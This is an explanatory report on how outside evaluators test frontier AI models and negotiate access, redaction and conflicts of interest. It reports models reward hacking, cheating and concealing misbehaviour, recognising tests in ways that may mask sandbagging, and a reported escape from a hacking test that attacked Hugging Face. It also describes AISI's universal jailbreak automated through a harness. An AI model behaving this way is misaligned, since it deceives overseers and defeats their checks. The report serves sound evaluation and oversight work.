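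Someone also has to check the runs scored as successes. OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some successes by reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scorer instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. METR's reviews take a lot of work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then check the flagged runs. Without these checks, even an honest evaluator would have published a figure about twice as high.

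A few rescored runs can have such a large effect because METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, very little data determines the crossing point. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its suite was unreliable above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research and development were getting harder to measure.

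### Matching the set-up to the claim

No single set-up is right for every evaluation. OpenAI's guidance ties the choice to the claim that the result has to support.

| Claim | Set-up | Version to test | What the score doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most a system can do | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | One that won't refuse the tasks | Whether it beats a system tested in a weaker set-up |
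| How two systems compare | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with the harness or harnesses fixed in advance | The versions a buyer can choose between | The most that either system can do |
| How strong the safeguards are | The strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount | The released one, with its safeguards on | Resistance to attackers with more money or skill |

Evaluators need separate versions because refusals can hide what a model can do. A model that refuses to write an attack program gets no credit for an ability it may well have. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual restrictions. Testing the model's abilities requires something like the railfree version, but it would be useless for testing safeguards.

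Testing every model with the same set-up can still favour some of them. If newer models gain more from a large budget, whoever sets the budget can affect the ranking. Publishing scores at several budgets solves most of that problem. The harness is harder to equalise, because a model may work best with the tools its developer had in mind. OpenAI cites a case in which switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, changed measured performance and cost on one benchmark, CORE-Bench. It also suggests its own open-source Codex as a shared harness. Codex is convenient but probably suits OpenAI's models better than their rivals, so a buyer comparing developers should ask for results in at least one other harness.

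Averages can also mislead someone deciding whether to upgrade. The Decoder reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of AISI's tasks.

AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards shows how much effort the third kind of claim requires. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden hacking material for all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the method into each conversation and continued the conversation when the safeguards blocked a reply. Someone typing requests one at a time might have judged the safeguards much stronger. OpenAI warns that an evaluator with too large a budget could overstate the danger, which is a fair point if the claim concerns amateurs but not if it concerns a hostile state.

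### Mistakes in either direction

A developer that wants a high score can try several harnesses, allow many attempts and not look hard for cheating. In a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score suits the developer better, it can get one by using a plain harness and a small budget.

Outside evaluators can unintentionally understate a model's abilities because they have too little time. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report, but AISI has low confidence that they show the most a model can do. Manual work to draw out abilities and devise attacks takes one to two weeks. Full attacks by experts, sometimes with studies of human users, can take several more weeks.

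AISI planned to move to a slower level of testing only if a faster one produced something concerning or surprising. This saves a lot of effort, but the first test is also the most likely to miss an ability, and if it does, nobody runs the better test. AISI listed this as an open problem. An evaluator could reduce the risk by also running the slower test on a few models with unremarkable first results, to see how often the quick test is wrong.

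A developer that gives an outside evaluator only five days with a model has in effect chosen a weaker test. METR's whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first use a small set of development tasks to learn how the new model behaves, choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these runs take a day, but they take longer when the software breaks or a task needs repair.

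Outsiders also make plain errors. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting that had affected its published measurements. It could correct the mistake publicly because it publishes its analysis code and data, which developers often don't do for their internal tests.

### Accepting the developer's harness and advice

The main reason to accept the developer's help is that its engineers know which settings make the model fail for silly reasons. Testing the model in the developer's software is also realistic if customers will use it there. An outsider who refuses all help to stay independent may end up testing a badly configured system.

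A developer that advises on setup gains influence over a part of the test that outsiders rarely see. Its advice can favour one kind of task, or leave out a tool that would have revealed a dangerous ability. It can also affect how the model behaves. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats. An evaluator that needs good relations with developers may also find it awkward to ignore a setup guide. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with companies had affected some of its judgement calls.

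Ideally, the evaluator runs the tasks in both its own harness and the developer's, keeps everything else the same, and publishes both results. In a test for dangerous abilities, the evaluator should give most weight to the higher score, since the developer has no obvious reason to inflate it. Advice that lowers a danger score needs a written justification. In a product test, the developer does have a reason to inflate the score, so a buyer should rely on the harness it will use and treat a much higher score in a special harness as a sign of what might be possible with a lot of engineering.

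If the evaluator can't afford two full runs, it can do the second on a random sample of the tasks. If the developer picked the sample, the second run would no longer be an independent check.

### Tracing a gap between two runs

When the developer and an outsider report different scores, as happened with OpenAI's o3 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the most useful next step is to remove the differences between their set-ups one at a time. Suppose a developer reports 80% on a coding test and an outsider gets 62%. The outsider switches to the developer's harness and gets 69%, then raises the token budget to match and gets 76%. Scoring a few disputed answers the developer's way brings the result to 80%. The harness and budget then account for 14 of the 18 points, and scoring for the other four.

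The order of the changes can affect these shares. Extra tokens may be very useful in a harness that saves earlier work but almost useless in one that doesn't save it. An evaluator who changed the budget first might have credited the harness with nearly all the gain. Trying both orders on at least some of the tasks shows whether the order matters.

Because both runs use the same tasks, they give a more precise comparison than two separate samples would. If *b* tasks succeed only in the developer's set-up and *c* only in the outsider's, out of *n* tasks,

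gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*,

SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n*.

If an agent attempts the same 200 tasks in the developer's set-up and an outsider's, and passes 30 only in the developer's and 10 only in the outsider's, the gap is 10 points with a standard error of 3.1. Two separate samples of 200 tasks, with scores of 70% and 60%, would have a standard error of 4.7. Using the same tasks also identifies the 40 where the results differ, and an evaluator can often find the cause faster by reading those runs than by statistical analysis. Some differences will be luck, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next in an identical set-up. Running each set-up several times shows how many differences are due to luck.

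The host that runs the model can also cause errors in an evaluation. Anyone can offer to host a downloadable model, and some hosts run it incorrectly. METR looks for a host that is stable, runs the model correctly, and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks. An outside evaluator who uses a faulty host will underrate the model, and may waste weeks arguing with the developer about harnesses.

### The product and the developer interface

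A public chatbot is a model with additions, such as standing instructions, filters and safeguards for sensitive subjects. Evaluators often prefer to use the developer interface, or API, which lets programmers send questions to a model automatically. This is much quicker than typing into a website, but the API may leave out the additions.

Companies sometimes dismiss bad results on the grounds that the test used a different version from the one the public uses. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on a 2024 workshop at which more than 40 election officials and AI experts put voting questions to five models. None of the models correctly stated that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign hats at the polls. The test used developer interfaces, and Meta called it "meaningless". That is an overstatement, since other companies build services on these models, and their customers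 don't get Meta's additions. The objection is fair for Meta's own chatbot, which the test did not measure.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit, in June before the 2026 US midterms. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voting questions and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims, and asked all of them in English and Spanish. They reached five of the models through an API, with web search turned on. Meta offered no comparable interface, so they typed the 400 prompts for its model by hand.

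Seventy-one percent of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. About 12% were outdated or wrong, and most of the rest left out something a voter might need. The share of accurate and complete answers was 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 84% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Each score is based on 150 answers, so chance could explain the 5-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini but not the 20-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet. Every model did worse in Spanish.

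De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that the API may lack the election safeguards in the consumer products. A safeguard that sends voters to an official website might make up for an incomplete answer, or it might replace a good answer with a link. The researchers could have checked by typing 100 of the same questions into each company's public chatbot. If a chatbot did better than the API on 10 questions, worse on 10 and equally well on the rest, the gap would be zero with a standard error of about 4.5 points. That would rule out the interface as the explanation for a 20-point deficit, though not for a small one.

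The models tested were the right ones for finding out what ordinary voters would see. Sonnet 4.6 was available without a subscription, so its developer can't dismiss the result by pointing to a better paid model. But a developer can change a product's safeguards as an election approaches, so a result from June may no longer hold in November.

Evaluators who test the consumer product still have to score its answers correctly. CyberScoop reported on a study in which users in six states asked the free products questions about voting. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the error rates of two models had fallen to zero, but ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. A voter who relied on such a list might never learn that a candidate was running.

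### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer. It may also do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, which makes it look less able. Both can happen even when the evaluator and the developer are honest.

Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI's guidance, Apollo set up a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of a question set and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, compared with 0% of the comparison samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger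 signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The high scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in this test. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the threat was real, because it may have realized the threat was staged and given the answer that made it look honest.

Simple arithmetic shows how much recognition could distort a measurement of bad behaviour. If a model recognises a share *r* of tests, misbehaves at rate *u* when it does and at rate *v* when it doesn't,

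observed rate = *ru* + (1 − *r*)*v*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 52% of tests, the evaluator will observe misbehaviour in 4.8% of them, less than half the true rate. The model may recognise more tests than the evaluator can count, since it can recognise a test without writing that down.

Using an outside evaluator does not by itself prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Outside evaluators can write new tests that look like ordinary work, but so can developers, who also have records of real use to copy from. An outsider usually needs the model's full written reasoning to see signs of recognition, and only the developer can supply it. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo that access since GPT-5.

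METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and observed substantial reasoning about the test environment. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly. METR found this openness somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think ordinary testing before release can settle whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better, and argues that this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

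### The settings a report must state

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarises international guidance that evaluators should record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. That guidance doesn't cover AI agents, for which budgets and harnesses matter most. OpenAI's list is more useful for agents, even though a developer wrote it. A report on an agent should state at least the following and mark any details withheld for security.

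- The claim the set-up was meant to support: the most the system can do, a comparison, or the strength of its safeguards.
- The exact version, the dates of testing, the reasoning setting and which safeguards were on. The report should also say whether the evaluator used the public product, an API, another company's host or its own machines.
- The harness and tools, who chose them, and what advice the developer gave.
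- The budget in tokens, steps, time and money, with scores at two or more budgets. If the score was still rising at the largest, the report should call it a lower bound.
- The number of attempts at each task, and whether one success was enough.
- The number of working days the evaluator had, and which tasks it used for tuning.
- How many runs ended in a refusal or a technical fault, and how those runs counted.
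- Who checked the runs for cheating, how many results they changed, and the score before and after.
- How often the model appeared to recognise the test, and whether the evaluator could read its full reasoning. "No signs of recognition" means little from an evaluator who saw only the final answers.

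## Terms of access and the right to publish

An evaluator who wants to read a model's private reasoning, or the records of how it behaved in training, has to get them from the developer. In return, the developer usually wants some control over what the evaluator publishes. Their agreement therefore determines how much the evaluator can find out and make public.

### Levels of access

Black-box access is the shallowest level. The evaluator uses the public product or the developer interface and sees only the answers. This was enough to test whether chatbots gave voters correct information. The evaluator needs no special agreement, so the developer usually has no right to review the report.

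At the next level of access, the developer lets an outsider test a model before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and those for GPT-5 included tests of deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. An evaluator with this access can warn of problems before the public gets the model, but often can't see why the model behaves as it does.

Records of a model's reasoning help explain why it behaved as it did. The raw chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. An evaluator who can read the raw text may find that a model that behaved well had written that it might be in a test. Access to this text is sometimes called grey-box access, because part of the model's working is visible.

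White-box access covers a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the activations they produce on a given input. Interpretability researchers study these to work out how a model reaches its answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets this access without asking, but doesn't get the training records or a chance to question the developer's staff.

Employee-like access adds the company's tools, documents, data and people. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an evaluator might need it because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. Apollo's main example is the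 July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test. The example supports Apollo's argument, though Apollo had an interest in making it because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Deep access doesn't guarantee a reliable conclusion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how rigorous an audit is. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. An audit conducted inside the developer's office could still rank near the bottom of this scale if, for example, it lasts six weeks and relies on records the company selected.

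### Access that the developer can withdraw

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

Four days later, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objected that a bank can't opt out of supervision, while Anthropic can remove METR at any time, and METR's staff know it. Gyges also argued that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to check a company of thousands and too close to Anthropic socially and financially.

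A developer can still remove an evaluator, and no later announcement has resolved this problem. But a company that removes a well-known evaluator will have to explain why, which gives the evaluator some leverage. That leverage depends on the evaluator being free to tell people what happened, so the right to publish also protects its access.

Deeper access makes publishing harder because the evaluator's best evidence is more likely to be confidential. METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 are an example. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes. In November, METR did a much deeper assessment, and Anthropic removed a great deal even though it could remove only non-public information. The October review relied on a single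 document, while the November team had seen the company's research data.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

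Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions.

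By then METR had been working on its first deep assessment for two months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks, and included about fifteen staff interviews. The team also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and forecasts for a future model.

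METR published the assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, in which case the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

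Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's report acknowledged that its staff did not fully agree.

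The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

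Access to unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails when the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so the evaluators seem to have changed their minds because of the data.

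### What Anthropic removed

METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Mowshowitz notes that those details included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is important for judging how fast progress could become.

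The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without these disclosure rights, readers would have seen a report built around one benchmark index and might have assumed that METR had little other evidence. METR had the same rights for its companion review of Anthropic's risk report.

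Anthropic's reason is plausible, because rivals would learn a lot from its computing figures and forecasts. But the same reason would justify removing nearly any detailed evidence about how fast a company does research, and outsiders can't check whether a particular cut was necessary. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

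There is some evidence that Anthropic did not use redaction to hide bad news. METR published its finding that the company's public report had understated the acceleration, which is embarrassing for Anthropic. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast. A developer won't necessarily want to suppress a finding that worries safety researchers.

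In September, Cotra (2026), again writing independently of METR, had explained why this kind of redaction matters. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from one that favours the developer. Cotra thought METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, even though METR kept its prompts and code private. A careful reader could interpret the report's evidence about as well as Cotra could.

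The November assessment falls well short of that standard. It is good evidence that a competent team that saw the data and took no fee from Anthropic believed the pace had roughly doubled, but it gives outsiders much less help in judging whether the team was right. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, which would let somebody other than METR and Anthropic examine the missing evidence without giving it to competitors.

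### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Apollo and Transluce published their terms in some detail. The table compares these terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
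|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Anthropic's September pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk assessment with internal tools and data | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
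| Publication | Conclusions about risk, with no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models |
| If the two sides disagree | METR can disclose redactions and whether findings depend on them | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and disclose refusals of access |

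Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its team will see, including raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This right matters because without it readers can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing in some area or wasn't able to look.

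The restriction on internal-only models is more worrying. Transluce will have access to at least one of them but can't publish any results about it. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour may appear before release, and this restriction keeps evidence of such behaviour from the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will see them. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but every stage of the appeal process takes place within OpenAI and its foundation.

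Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people work inside the company. They will look for signs of subversion in training, tests and internal use, and examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo considers its right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", essential to the deal.

One of those limits concerns conversations with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or, say, the monitor's logs before it can publish that. This guards against publishing a misunderstanding, but it gives OpenAI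 a say over testimony about its own failures. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, using samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI chose the run, but committing to the largest leaves it little room to pick an easy one. When the programme began, METR and OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

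In a pilot, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is closer to supplementation than to a check on a claim. It is no less useful to OpenAI for that, but a buyer shouldn't count it as a fourth independent assessment.

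### Critics and replies

Many safety researchers thought the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff talk to one another. Von Arx argued that employees help an evaluator find blind spots. An outsider who doesn't know that a problem exists won't know which document to request.

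OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides can be right, since access to sensitive models doesn't make up for missing conversations. The evidence favours the critics on whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz reaches the same verdict but is glad that OpenAI voluntarily ran the pilots, with credible partners and useful questions. That is a fair judgement of a first attempt, provided the promised follow-ups go deeper. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early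 2027 but have not settled the details.

More access doesn't fix a poor test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important as well as access. An embedded evaluation is especially hard to repeat because a second team would need the same permission, and the models and records may have changed by then.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

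The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) offers five conditions for judging these terms. It has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The companies' terms meet some of the conditions much better than others.

The first condition is that evaluators be independent and keep full editorial control. This excludes evaluators that an AI company owns, does other significant business with, or pays according to their findings. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, although both accept free computing. Transluce nominally has full editorial control, but it is barred from publishing some of its results. Goodfire's help with debugging is harder to reconcile with the rule against other significant business.

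The second condition is that several organisations with different expertise take part and can disagree in public. OpenAI chose four organisations, but all four pilots concern alignment and safeguards, and none covers biological weapons, for example. Anthropic's list is more varied, and METR's November report disclosed disagreements within its team.

The gap is wider on transparency, the third condition. The Forum would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right covers any non-public information, and so does OpenAI's right to request redactions from Transluce. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The Forum also wants evaluators to have direct contact with the company's board, which Transluce has through the Safety and Security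 Committee.

The fourth condition is that evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions are protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and keep their funding. Transluce's published list of terms includes no such protection. An evaluator whose pilot ends in January and who hopes for a bigger project afterwards has an incentive to soften its criticism.

The fifth condition is access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to this, but the access in OpenAI's pilots does not, because of the lists of approved staff and the limited sets of models.

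Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, two months before Transluce accepted a pilot that doesn't meet the letter's conditions. An evaluator may reasonably take partial access in the hope of getting more, so the decision wasn't hypocritical, but it suggests that evaluators can't yet insist on the conditions they consider minimal.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

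An evaluator's right to interview staff is worth little if staff are afraid to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety.

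Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and replying that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to an evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, colleagues who don't know exactly what was prohibited may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible.

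OpenAI's pilots began five weeks later with a list of employees approved to talk to assessors. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The list may reassure the employees on it that they have permission to talk, but it doesn't help an employee who has noticed a problem and doesn't want managers to know who raised it. An evaluator working under such a rule should not treat a lack of complaints from staff as evidence that there are no problems.

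### Publishing only the best result

Developers can also mislead by choosing which accurate results people see. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem and developers block half of those 20 reports. Readers will see 90 reports, of which 10, or 11%, describe a serious problem, although the true rate is 20%. If evaluators could disclose that a report had been blocked, readers would at least know that ten were missing.

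Public leaderboards can suffer from a similar kind of selection. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers had been able to test many private variants on the site and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

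Luck inflates the best of many scores here, just as it does when a developer keeps tuning on a public benchmark. For *k* equally good variants whose measurement errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score will be too high, on average, by

expected excess = *c*ₖ × SE,

where *c*ₖ is the average of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With ten variants and a standard error of 10 points, the winner's score will be about 15 points too high. With 27 variants, the excess is about 20 points.

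On the Arena's rating scale, a 15-point lead means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 52% of the time. Few users would notice such a small difference, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close.

LMArena, which runs the site, defended the testing of unreleased models. It replied that its policy prevents developers from simply reporting their best private score, because it publishes a score only for the model a company actually releases. That is a good answer if the published rating uses only votes cast after the developer made its choice. If it also includes the earlier votes, the remaining excess is roughly

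15 × (old votes) / (old votes + new votes).

With as many new votes as old ones, the excess is still about 7.5 points. With nine times as many, it falls to 1.5.

New votes don't remove every advantage. If the variants really differ, a developer with 27 attempts can find the one that most appeals to the site's voters, perhaps because of its tone or the length of its answers. That variant's high rating will accurately reflect those voters' preferences, but a hospital or a law firm may learn very little from it. A reader should therefore ask how many variants the developer tried, as well as how many votes the winner received.

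### Clauses to look for in an agreement

A commissioner can ask for the following clauses before work starts. A reader can look for them in a published evaluation, and should be more cautious about the results if they are missing.

| Clause | What its absence implies |
|---|---|
| A minimum period of access, which the developer can end early only for listed reasons | The developer can stop the work when it dislikes the early findings |
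| The right to request more access and to publish refusals | A report with no bad findings may mean that the evaluator couldn't look in the right place |
| No veto over conclusions | Favourable reports may be the ones that survived |
| A short list of grounds for redaction, with a deadline for the developer's review | "Non-public" can cover almost all the evidence, and a long delay can work like a veto |
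| The right to disclose redactions and whether findings depend on the removed material | A report that looks complete may lack its strongest evidence |
| Permission to publish results on internal models, or to give them to a named outside authority | Problems that appear before release may stay within the company |
| Private interviews, with written protection for staff who take part | Silence from employees is weak evidence of safety |
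| Protection for the evaluator against lawsuits and loss of agreed work | The evaluator has a reason to soften criticism |
| A public count of the variants tested and assessments begun | The published result may be the best of many |

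## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A good access agreement limits what a developer can do to a report, but it doesn't remove conflicts of interest, which are the evaluator's own financial or personal reasons to prefer one result. To find them, a reader has to know who chose the evaluator, where its money comes from, and where its staff have worked or hope to work.

### Ties that can change a result

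Evaluators differ on whether to charge the AI companies whose systems they test. METR takes no fees from them. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. Apollo Research generally charges a market rate because it wants AI evaluation to resemble larger, established industries. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from the organisations it tests. A fixed fee doesn't reward a favourable finding, but an evaluator that earns half its income from one developer may still soften its wording or skip an awkward test for fear of losing that income.

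Donors can influence an evaluator, though a donation may look more independent than a fee because the donor isn't buying a particular test. Donors can stop giving without explanation. They can also steer an evaluator towards some subjects and away from others, and readers of a finished report can't see which tests went unfunded.

Owning shares in the developer creates a more direct interest, because a damaging report can lower their value, especially when the developer is about to sell shares to the public. This applies to shares owned by the evaluator's staff and, less directly, by its donors.

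Free computing is a form of support that is easy to overlook. METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR's costs would rise on work unrelated to that company.

Past jobs can bias an evaluator in either direction. A former employee may go easy on old colleagues, defend work they did there, or hold a grudge. Someone hoping for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. Having friends or partners there can also bias an evaluator. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

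A competitor's investment in the evaluator is more likely to make results too harsh. Readers who look only for leniency will miss it.

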